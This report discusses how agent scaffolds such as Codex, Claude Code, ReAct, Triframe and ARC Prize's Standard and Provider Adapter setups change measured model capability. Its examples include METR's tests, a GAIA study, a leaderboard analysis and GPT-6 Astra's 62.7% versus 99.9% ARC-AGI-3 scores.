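OpenAI came closer to giving a safety reason for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High in cybersecurity. The rating was a precaution, as OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could automate a whole cyberattack. In *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), OpenAI promised to "safely enable API access soon" without explaining what remained to be done. Fortune (2026) reported that the potential for harm was greatest if people automated the model or used it at scale. An API makes both easier, which may be why OpenAI opened the model to subscribers first.

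These delays were short compared with the four months or more that developers waited for Deep Research. How much testers missed in the meantime depends on the model. OpenAI's own results, all at extra-high reasoning effort, allow a rough comparison:

| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 55.6% | 56.4% | 56.8% |
| SWE-Lancer (paid programming jobs) | 74.6% | 76.0% | 81.4% |
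| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (jobs done by typing commands) | 62.2% | 64.0% | 77.3% |
| Hacking challenges | 67.7% | 67.4% | 77.6% |
| OSWorld-Verified (office tasks on a visual desktop) | 37.9% | 38.2% | 64.7% |

GPT-5.2-Codex scored within 2 points of ordinary GPT-5.2 on every test, so a tester who used the ordinary model instead would have got nearly the same results. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 10 points higher than both on hacking and more than 26 points higher on desktop tasks. For 19 days in February, subscribers therefore had a considerably stronger model than testers could call through the API, though it was not considerably stronger at the kind of work in SWE-Bench Pro.

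Testers could have used GPT-5.3-Codex through a subscription, but they would have faced two problems. When GPT-5-Codex came out, OpenAI said a Plus subscription was enough for "a few focused coding sessions each week" and a Pro subscription for a full working week. Both are far less than METR's thousand or so runs require. OpenAI's systems could also send requests that looked like risky cybersecurity work to GPT-5.2, so a tester who tried hacking challenges in Codex might have measured the older model unless OpenAI had approved the tester for its Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

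OpenAI gave METR an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November, 15 days before its launch to subscribers. The evaluation took two weeks, so it ended before the delay began. On 12 November OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version METR was testing and said METR should ideally repeat its runs. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the published report, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. It is unclear whether METR had similar access to the other three models.

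The changelog lists no API model with Codex in its name after GPT-5.3-Codex. The delays for OpenAI's leading general models have since been shorter, with one day for GPT-5.5 and none for GPT-6 Astra.

### A Codex model without Codex

A model may lack a feature that the product provides even after it reaches the API. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work through compaction, in which the system shortens the record of earlier work when the model's context is nearly full. Codex does this automatically, and OpenAI has seen the model keep working on one task for more than 24 hours.

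At first, API users had to request compaction themselves. According to a reply in OpenAI's forum thread *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is now available in the API*, the automatic alternative dropped the oldest text. A tester who relied on that option could have underestimated the model on long tasks. OpenAI added compaction on its own servers in February 2026.

METR had already tried Codex and a simple scaffold with automatic compaction. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes on METR's usual scaffold, but an estimated time horizon of less than an hour in Codex. METR called this finding preliminary because it could not run the two scaffolds on exactly the same tasks. The compaction scaffold also seemed to do worse than METR's usual one. The Codex result is surprising, since OpenAI had trained the model for Codex, and it was one reason to make a more careful comparison.

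### How METR's four scaffolds work

In February 2026 METR compared Claude Code and Codex with the two scaffolds it uses for most of its measurements, ReAct and Triframe. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe.

| Scaffold | Model | How it works | Token budget per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Opus 4.5 | The model takes an action, sees the result and repeats | 8 million |
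| Claude Code | Opus 4.5 | A similar loop, but the model can start helper agents to search code or plan | 8 million |
| Triframe | GPT-5 | Several copies of the model propose and rate possible actions before each step | 16 million |
| Codex | GPT-5 | A simple loop with a more sophisticated tool for editing files | 16 million |

Triframe is the most elaborate of the four. Before every action, one copy of the model generates advice on strategy, several others propose actions in parallel, and another group compares the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action. It uses parallel test-time compute on every step of the task, whereas a product such as Deep Think uses it to produce an answer.

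Claude Code and Codex come with much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, including advice to keep a to-do list during long tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised them for their own models, whereas METR had not tuned ReAct or Triframe for any particular company's models. Preliminary tests suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so METR compared Claude Code with ReAct and Codex with Triframe.

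METR started from existing versions of the two products for automated testing. It added messages telling the model how many tokens it had left, and made the software retry requests that timed out. After the runs, it looked for tasks where a product had done much worse than METR's own scaffold and read the records of those attempts. In some cases the scoring software had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR scored them again. It also searched all the runs for cheating.

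### What the bootstrap showed

METR used bootstrapping to judge whether the differences could be due to chance. This method estimates how the result might have changed if METR had chosen a somewhat different set of tasks. A computer draws tasks at random from the real set until it has as many as before. It can draw the same task more than once, so tasks A, B, C, D and E might become A, A, C, E and E. The computer calculates the time horizon for both scaffolds on this new set, called a bootstrap sample, and repeats the process many times. A scaffold that is clearly better should have the longer time horizon in almost every sample.

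Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the bootstrap samples, about what chance would give. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant, since by the usual standard one side must win in about 97.5% of the samples. The GPT-5 comparison leans towards METR's Triframe scaffold, but not strongly enough to conclude that Triframe is better.

These percentages show how consistently one scaffold won but don't measure the size of its advantage. Time horizon estimates are imprecise. METR's 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours and 50 minutes. Comparing two scaffolds on the same tasks is more precise than this range suggests, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks affects both. Still, the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for either product.

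METR also checked whether the products had run out of tokens. Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by 8 million tokens, so METR ran that combination again with 32 million. The preliminary time horizon barely changed. METR did not repeat the Codex runs with a larger budget.

### How far the result extends

METR used GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, which made the scaffolds easier to compare but left out the training that OpenAI gives models for Codex. METR thinks GPT-5-Codex might be much better at using the scaffold, though it doubts that the time horizon would more than double. A tester who missed a doubling would still be about four or seven months behind, because that is how long time horizons took to double on the two trends METR considered in late 2025.

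The earlier test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max makes such a large gain less likely, because that model had the special training and still did worse in Codex than in METR's scaffold. The evidence is imperfect because the tasks differed, but it addresses the main gap in the February experiment.

METR also acknowledges that its versions of the two products were rough. Small changes, such as telling the model not to give up early, might have improved the results moderately. An engineer who used Claude Code every day might have found such changes sooner than a tester setting it up for an experiment.

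The most important difference from ordinary use is that METR's tasks run without human input, while programmers usually check on Claude Code and Codex as they work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan, noticed at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. On a task with a limited number of queries, it used most of them in an automated script that didn't print the results. A programmer watching could have corrected any of these mistakes.

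The experiment is therefore good evidence that METR was not greatly underestimating what these models could do alone. It is much weaker evidence of what a programmer and a model can do together in Codex or Claude Code. METR also saw no major improvement in earlier trials of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and it expects to repeat the comparison as new models come out.

### Larger differences on GAIA

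*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), a study of five models from June 2026, found much larger effects. GAIA is the set of practical questions OpenAI had used for Deep Research. Starace used 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the next, and planned three attempts at each question for every combination of model and scaffold.

One scaffold was a standard ReAct loop. Another, Planner-Actor-Rater, gave the model separate roles for dividing the task into parts, carrying them out and reviewing progress. The third had the model write a complete plan without tools, then start afresh to carry it out. The table shows the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold, excluding attempts affected by a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's models.

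| Model | Level 1 gap (points) | Level 2 gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The best of three scores will almost always exceed the worst, even if the scaffolds are equally good, so the smallest gaps are weak evidence that one scaffold is better. Opus 4.7 answered 84% of the Level 2 questions correctly with Planner-Actor-Rater and 56% with ReAct, a 28-point gap that is too large to explain this way. Starace predicted before the experiment that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. This held for the three Claude models at Level 1 but not at Level 2, where the strongest gained the most.

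Part of that 28-point gap may come from tools. ReAct had a web browser but no web search or text editor, while the other two scaffolds had search and an editor but not the same browser. Those two had identical tools, so comparing them gives a fairer estimate of the effect of scaffold design. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% on Level 2 when it planned first and 75.2% with Planner-Actor-Rater, a difference of about 11 points. Scaffold design therefore seems to matter, but by less than 28 points.

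Starace also turned off the models' reasoning modes to control costs. A scaffold that makes a model plan and check its work may help more when the model has not already done so in its own reasoning, so the same test with reasoning on might show smaller gaps, particularly for the strongest models.

Planner-Actor-Rater resembles Triframe, but Starace considers it too different to count as a reproduction. With GPT-5.5, it scored less than 2 points higher than ReAct on Level 2, a difference that could easily be chance. The study did not include Claude Code or Codex, so it doesn't contradict METR's finding about them.

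### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked for scaffold effects in existing results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of scores and costs for AI agents. It covers 18 models and several benchmarks, and typically includes results for a model with both a general scaffold and one built for the benchmark.

In the most extreme cases, switching from the general scaffold to a specialised one cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy about 100-fold. The researchers compare this with the price of AI at a given level of performance, which falls about tenfold a year, so the switch was worth roughly two years of progress. A tester with a small fixed budget could easily mistake this difference in cost for a difference in the highest score a model can reach, because an expensive scaffold would use up the money before the model had solved many tasks.

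Scaffolds also changed which models looked best. On GAIA, the model rankings from two scaffolds had a correlation of only 0.17, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, so any two models had about a 58% chance of keeping the same order when the scaffold changed. Rankings on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, were much more stable.

Claude Code did exceptionally well on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research results using the research code. This is the clearest evidence here that a developer's product can outperform a tester's scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic may train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust the scaffold to suit the model, which outsiders could not easily copy, but they cannot confirm this from their data. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on tasks meant to make it work better in Codex CLI,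 and that its engineers adapted the scaffold for GPT-5.3-Codex.

The analysis has weaknesses that a controlled experiment would avoid. Most of the specialised scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so their effects are hard to separate from the benchmark's. They may also fit that benchmark so closely that they would do poorly on others. The researchers describe the work as a first attempt and had Claude Opus do the data analysis under their guidance.

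### Why the findings differ

METR compared scaffolds that were already good. It chose the better of its own scaffolds for each model, repaired scoring errors and allowed millions of tokens per attempt. Starace used a standard ReAct scaffold without adjusting it, and the leaderboard compares one general scaffold with others built for particular tests. An untuned scaffold can perform much worse than a good one even if several good ones perform about equally. METR's result is therefore less reassuring for a tester who does little elicitation than it is for METR.

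The scaffold's effect probably also depends on the task. Most of METR's tasks involve software, where a model mainly needs to run commands and edit files, and all four scaffolds allow that. GAIA often requires searching the web, so a missing search tool can lower a score substantially. Other kinds of task may depend on the scaffold even more, since GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores differed widely between two scaffolds. However, Starace cites a study of six models in which scaffolds had little effect on safety benchmarks when the question format stayed the same.

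Models also respond differently to the same scaffold, so one that suits one model may be unfair to another. On Level 2 of GAIA, Planner-Actor-Rater clearly helped all three Claude models but not Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5. When Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five, had to write a whole plan first, it got only 22.6% of the Level 1 questions right, far less than with either other scaffold. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% with the same plan-first scaffold. A weak model may write a poor plan and then follow it, though the study does not establish the cause.

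Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold to see whether a score is fragile. Gundlach and colleagues suggest testing with the scaffold people actually use to predict ordinary performance, or taking the best of several to find a model's limits. Safety testers usually want the limits, so they have more reason to include Codex or Claude Code, even if these products often do no better than the testers' own scaffolds.

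This has become easier for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI has maintained a version of Codex's scaffold for developers' agents since September 2026, according to its *Changelog*. Testers who use it give up some control, because OpenAI can change it between tests. On 30 October, for example, OpenAI made compaction run in the background by default, which may make agents use more tokens. Testers who need a fixed scaffold can still keep one version of the open-source Codex CLI and run every model in it.

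## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two scaffolds

METR found no significant difference between its own scaffolds and those of Codex and Claude Code, but the scaffold made a large difference when ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra through the API in September 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's newest set of puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with a scaffold that treats every developer's models alike and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own methods for managing a long conversation. Any developer can use those methods, so the lower score was due to the choice of scaffold, not a lack of access.

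### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games, whereas ARC Prize's earlier tests were puzzles. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calls these games environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The game waits for each move, so reflexes don't help. The first level is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

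ARC Prize says humans can solve every game. Ten members of the public tried each one, and it qualified if at least two finished all its levels, so a game could qualify even if most people can't solve it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 games ARC Prize has published.

ARC Prize keeps another 55 games for testing commercial models through their APIs, and 55 more for its own competition. It made these hidden games unlike the public ones because it believes leading models had, in effect, practised for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the colour numbering of those puzzles although the prompt had not mentioned it, which is a reason for some caution about its high ARC-AGI-2 scores.

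### How the score works

A model earns points for finishing levels in few moves. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a scaffold for visual games, gives the formula in ARC Prize's scoring software:

level score = min(1.15, (h ÷ a)²)

Here a is the number of actions the model took, and h is roughly the median number taken by successful human players. Reasoning does not count as an action, however long it takes. A model that takes twice the human number of actions gets 25% for the level. ARC Prize stops the model at five times the human number, when the level is worth at most 4%.

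Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. A model that finishes the first three levels at the human pace and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40%. If it needs twice as many actions as a human on the third level, it scores (1 + 2 + 0.75) ÷ 15, or 25%. A very efficient level can make up for a slow one, but the score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The scoring heavily penalizes a model that loses track of what it has learned, because it misses the levels with the most weight.

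### What the adapter changes

The Standard scaffold gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to write. OpenAI examined the official scaffold in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, and found two problems.

The model reasoned privately before each move, and the scaffold discarded this reasoning as soon as the model had moved. On the next turn the model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out much of the game again. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also began to delete the oldest messages, which could include the moves from which the model had learned the rules.

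The Provider Adapter scaffold changes both. With OpenAI's Responses API, the tester's program sends the previous response's identifier with each new request, and the API restores the earlier reasoning, which the tester cannot read. Compaction replaces old messages with a summary. OpenAI says it trains its models this way and uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and Codex.

OpenAI first tested the settings on the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. Anyone can study those games, so ARC Prize's test of Astra on the 55 semi-private games is better evidence.

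### Twelve runs of the same model

ARC Prize published its results on 3 September, according to Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score and a cost for both scaffolds at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
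|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The two headline scores are the best from each column, and they come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at max effort to about 80 at low. Effort hardly affected the score with the adapter. Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard scaffold at max effort.

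ARC Prize does not say how many games account for the difference. A gap of 37.2 points on 55 games is equivalent to about 20 perfect games, but it may be spread in small amounts across many more. ARC Prize reports 167 cases in which both scaffolds solved the same game at the same effort setting, which is 35% of 480 cases if it ran all 80 public and semi-private games at all six settings. In those 167 cases, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. Across all the runs, they were about 3.7 times as fast.

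The better method was also cheaper because Astra did not have to work out the game again on every turn. But both scaffolds were expensive. At list prices, the 12 runs cost about $358,500, and each run exceeded the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. ARC Prize accepts API credits from developers, so it may have paid less, but few university groups could afford to repeat the experiment.

It is unclear which of the two settings helped more. The adapter still added 61.5 points with effort set to none, when the API would have had little reasoning to retain if that setting really turns off private reasoning. Compaction, or some other difference in how the adapter handles the record, may explain most of that gain. On the Standard scaffold, Astra also scored higher with effort set to none than with low effort. It may have reasoned more in its visible replies, which the scaffold could carry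 forward. Chance may also have played a part, because ARC Prize runs each configuration only once.

### The case for a uniform scaffold

ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models. If two models run under different conditions, a difference in their scores may come from the conditions. ARC Prize also believes that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games without a provider's special features.

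ARC Prize had good reason to distrust scaffolds when it designed the test. It had hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games, then tried the scaffolds on other games. One scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. A high score with such a scaffold is due in large part to the people who designed it.

OpenAI's launch table compares ARC-AGI-3 scores obtained under different conditions. It lists 99.9% for Astra, which OpenAI claims "saturates" the benchmark, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Only Astra's score came from the adapter, as a footnote partly explains. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the comparable scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage had repeated the mismatch.

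A forum reader quoted another note in which OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol would score about 30% with the same scaffold as Astra. By that estimate, Astra leads Sol by about 70 points with the adapter, compared with 55 on the Standard scaffold. Both leads are very large for one generation, but well below the 92-point lead in OpenAI's table.

### What uniform conditions can hide

A scaffold that discards a model's earlier reasoning can hurt one model more than another, even under identical conditions. OpenAI trains its models to rely on that reasoning, and another developer's model may depend on it less. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes an unresolved dispute over whether ARC Prize had also used an older style of OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered.

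The ranking of GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 is therefore less certain than their Standard scores suggest. OpenAI claimed that Sol's 38.3% beat Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score came from the public games and Opus 5's from the semi-private ones. OpenAI later estimated Sol's score at about 30%, which would make the two roughly equal, and Opus 5 might also improve with Anthropic's own context management.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded to OpenAI's July results by ruling out scaffolds built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general API settings open to all users, and welcomed OpenAI's work on how best to test its models. He said that different settings for different providers would create "a potential parity issue", but that he could accept this if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

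ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores with separate labels. This is sensible because no single scaffold can both test every model under the same conditions, which buyers need when choosing between them, and give each model the conditions that suit it best, which are needed to find out how much it can do.

### Other models and objections to the adapter

Opus 5, the obvious rival, does not seem to have an official Provider Adapter score. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16% at high effort and notes that the testing period was too short for a run at max effort. Other groups have run Opus 5 in their own scaffolds. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, claims 99.95% with every level completed, and TNW reports that an Nvidia scaffold also completed every level.

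These results probably come from the public games because, according to *Schema* (2026), ARC Prize does not release the other sets for general research. A perfect score on those games is not impressive in itself, because ARC Prize has published a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. Even so, the results suggest that Astra may not be the only model whose Standard score is far below what it can reach.

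Testers using the adapter cannot inspect the reasoning that the API carries forward, so they cannot check what helped the model. OpenAI could also change either feature between tests, as it has changed the scaffold it maintains for developers' agents. But the Standard scaffold has changed too. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions a revised prompt that explicitly invites models to carry notes forward, so the earliest leaderboard scores come from slightly different instructions.

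Critics also object to how companies select scores. TNW reports that OpenAI's draft for journalists listed an ARC-AGI-3 score of 98.6%, and the later launch post listed a higher one. The draft figure matches Astra's score at max effort and the launch figure matches its score at high effort, so OpenAI probably switched to the best of the six runs. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the term "benchmaxxing" for repeating tests under different conditions until the score improves. The choice of run matters little here because all six adapter scores were above 96%.

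TNW also objects that OpenAI sells a model, whereas an assembled system scored the 99.9%. This is a fair objection for developers who call Astra without turning on the two settings, but ChatGPT and Codex subscribers do get an assembled system. The adapter is closer to that system than the Standard scaffold is, though not an exact copy. For example, Codex can run code, and at Astra's launch it gained an experimental feature that lets the model keep notes and search its earlier work, so it relies less on summaries.

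### A gap that testers can close themselves

Outsiders could not have closed the early gap for Deep Research by changing a setting, because they could not call its model. With Astra, ARC Prize had the same model and both sets of features from the start, but testers did not know how much these features mattered until the developer itself investigated a puzzling score.

Other API-based testers could make the same mistake. OpenAI says this was not the first time it had traced a low score on a public benchmark to a generic scaffold that dropped the model's reasoning. A score of 7.8% was bound to attract attention because the model could solve open problems in mathematics, but probably nobody would investigate if the mistake lowered a model's score by 5 points on an ordinary benchmark. Testers can check for the problem by running a sample of tasks with and without the reasoning retained, which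 may even save money on long tasks.

The 37-point gap is not evidence of a similar gap in other kinds of work. ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case because a player must remember discoveries over a long series of moves. ARC Prize stresses that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real problems, and says it is not claiming that Astra has general intelligence. In OpenAI's launch table, Astra scores 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 60.9.

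ARC-AGI-3 does not measure dangerous capability. A model that can learn an unfamiliar game may or may not be able to break into a network or help someone make a weapon, and OpenAI based its Critical cybersecurity rating for Astra on other tests. The choice of scaffold could still affect safety testing, because a long cyberattack also requires the attacker to remember what has already failed. If a scaffold simply deletes the oldest text, the model could fail because it lost that information, and testers could wrongly conclude that it is safe. AISI avoided part of this problem in its long runs by having the model summarise its earlier work.
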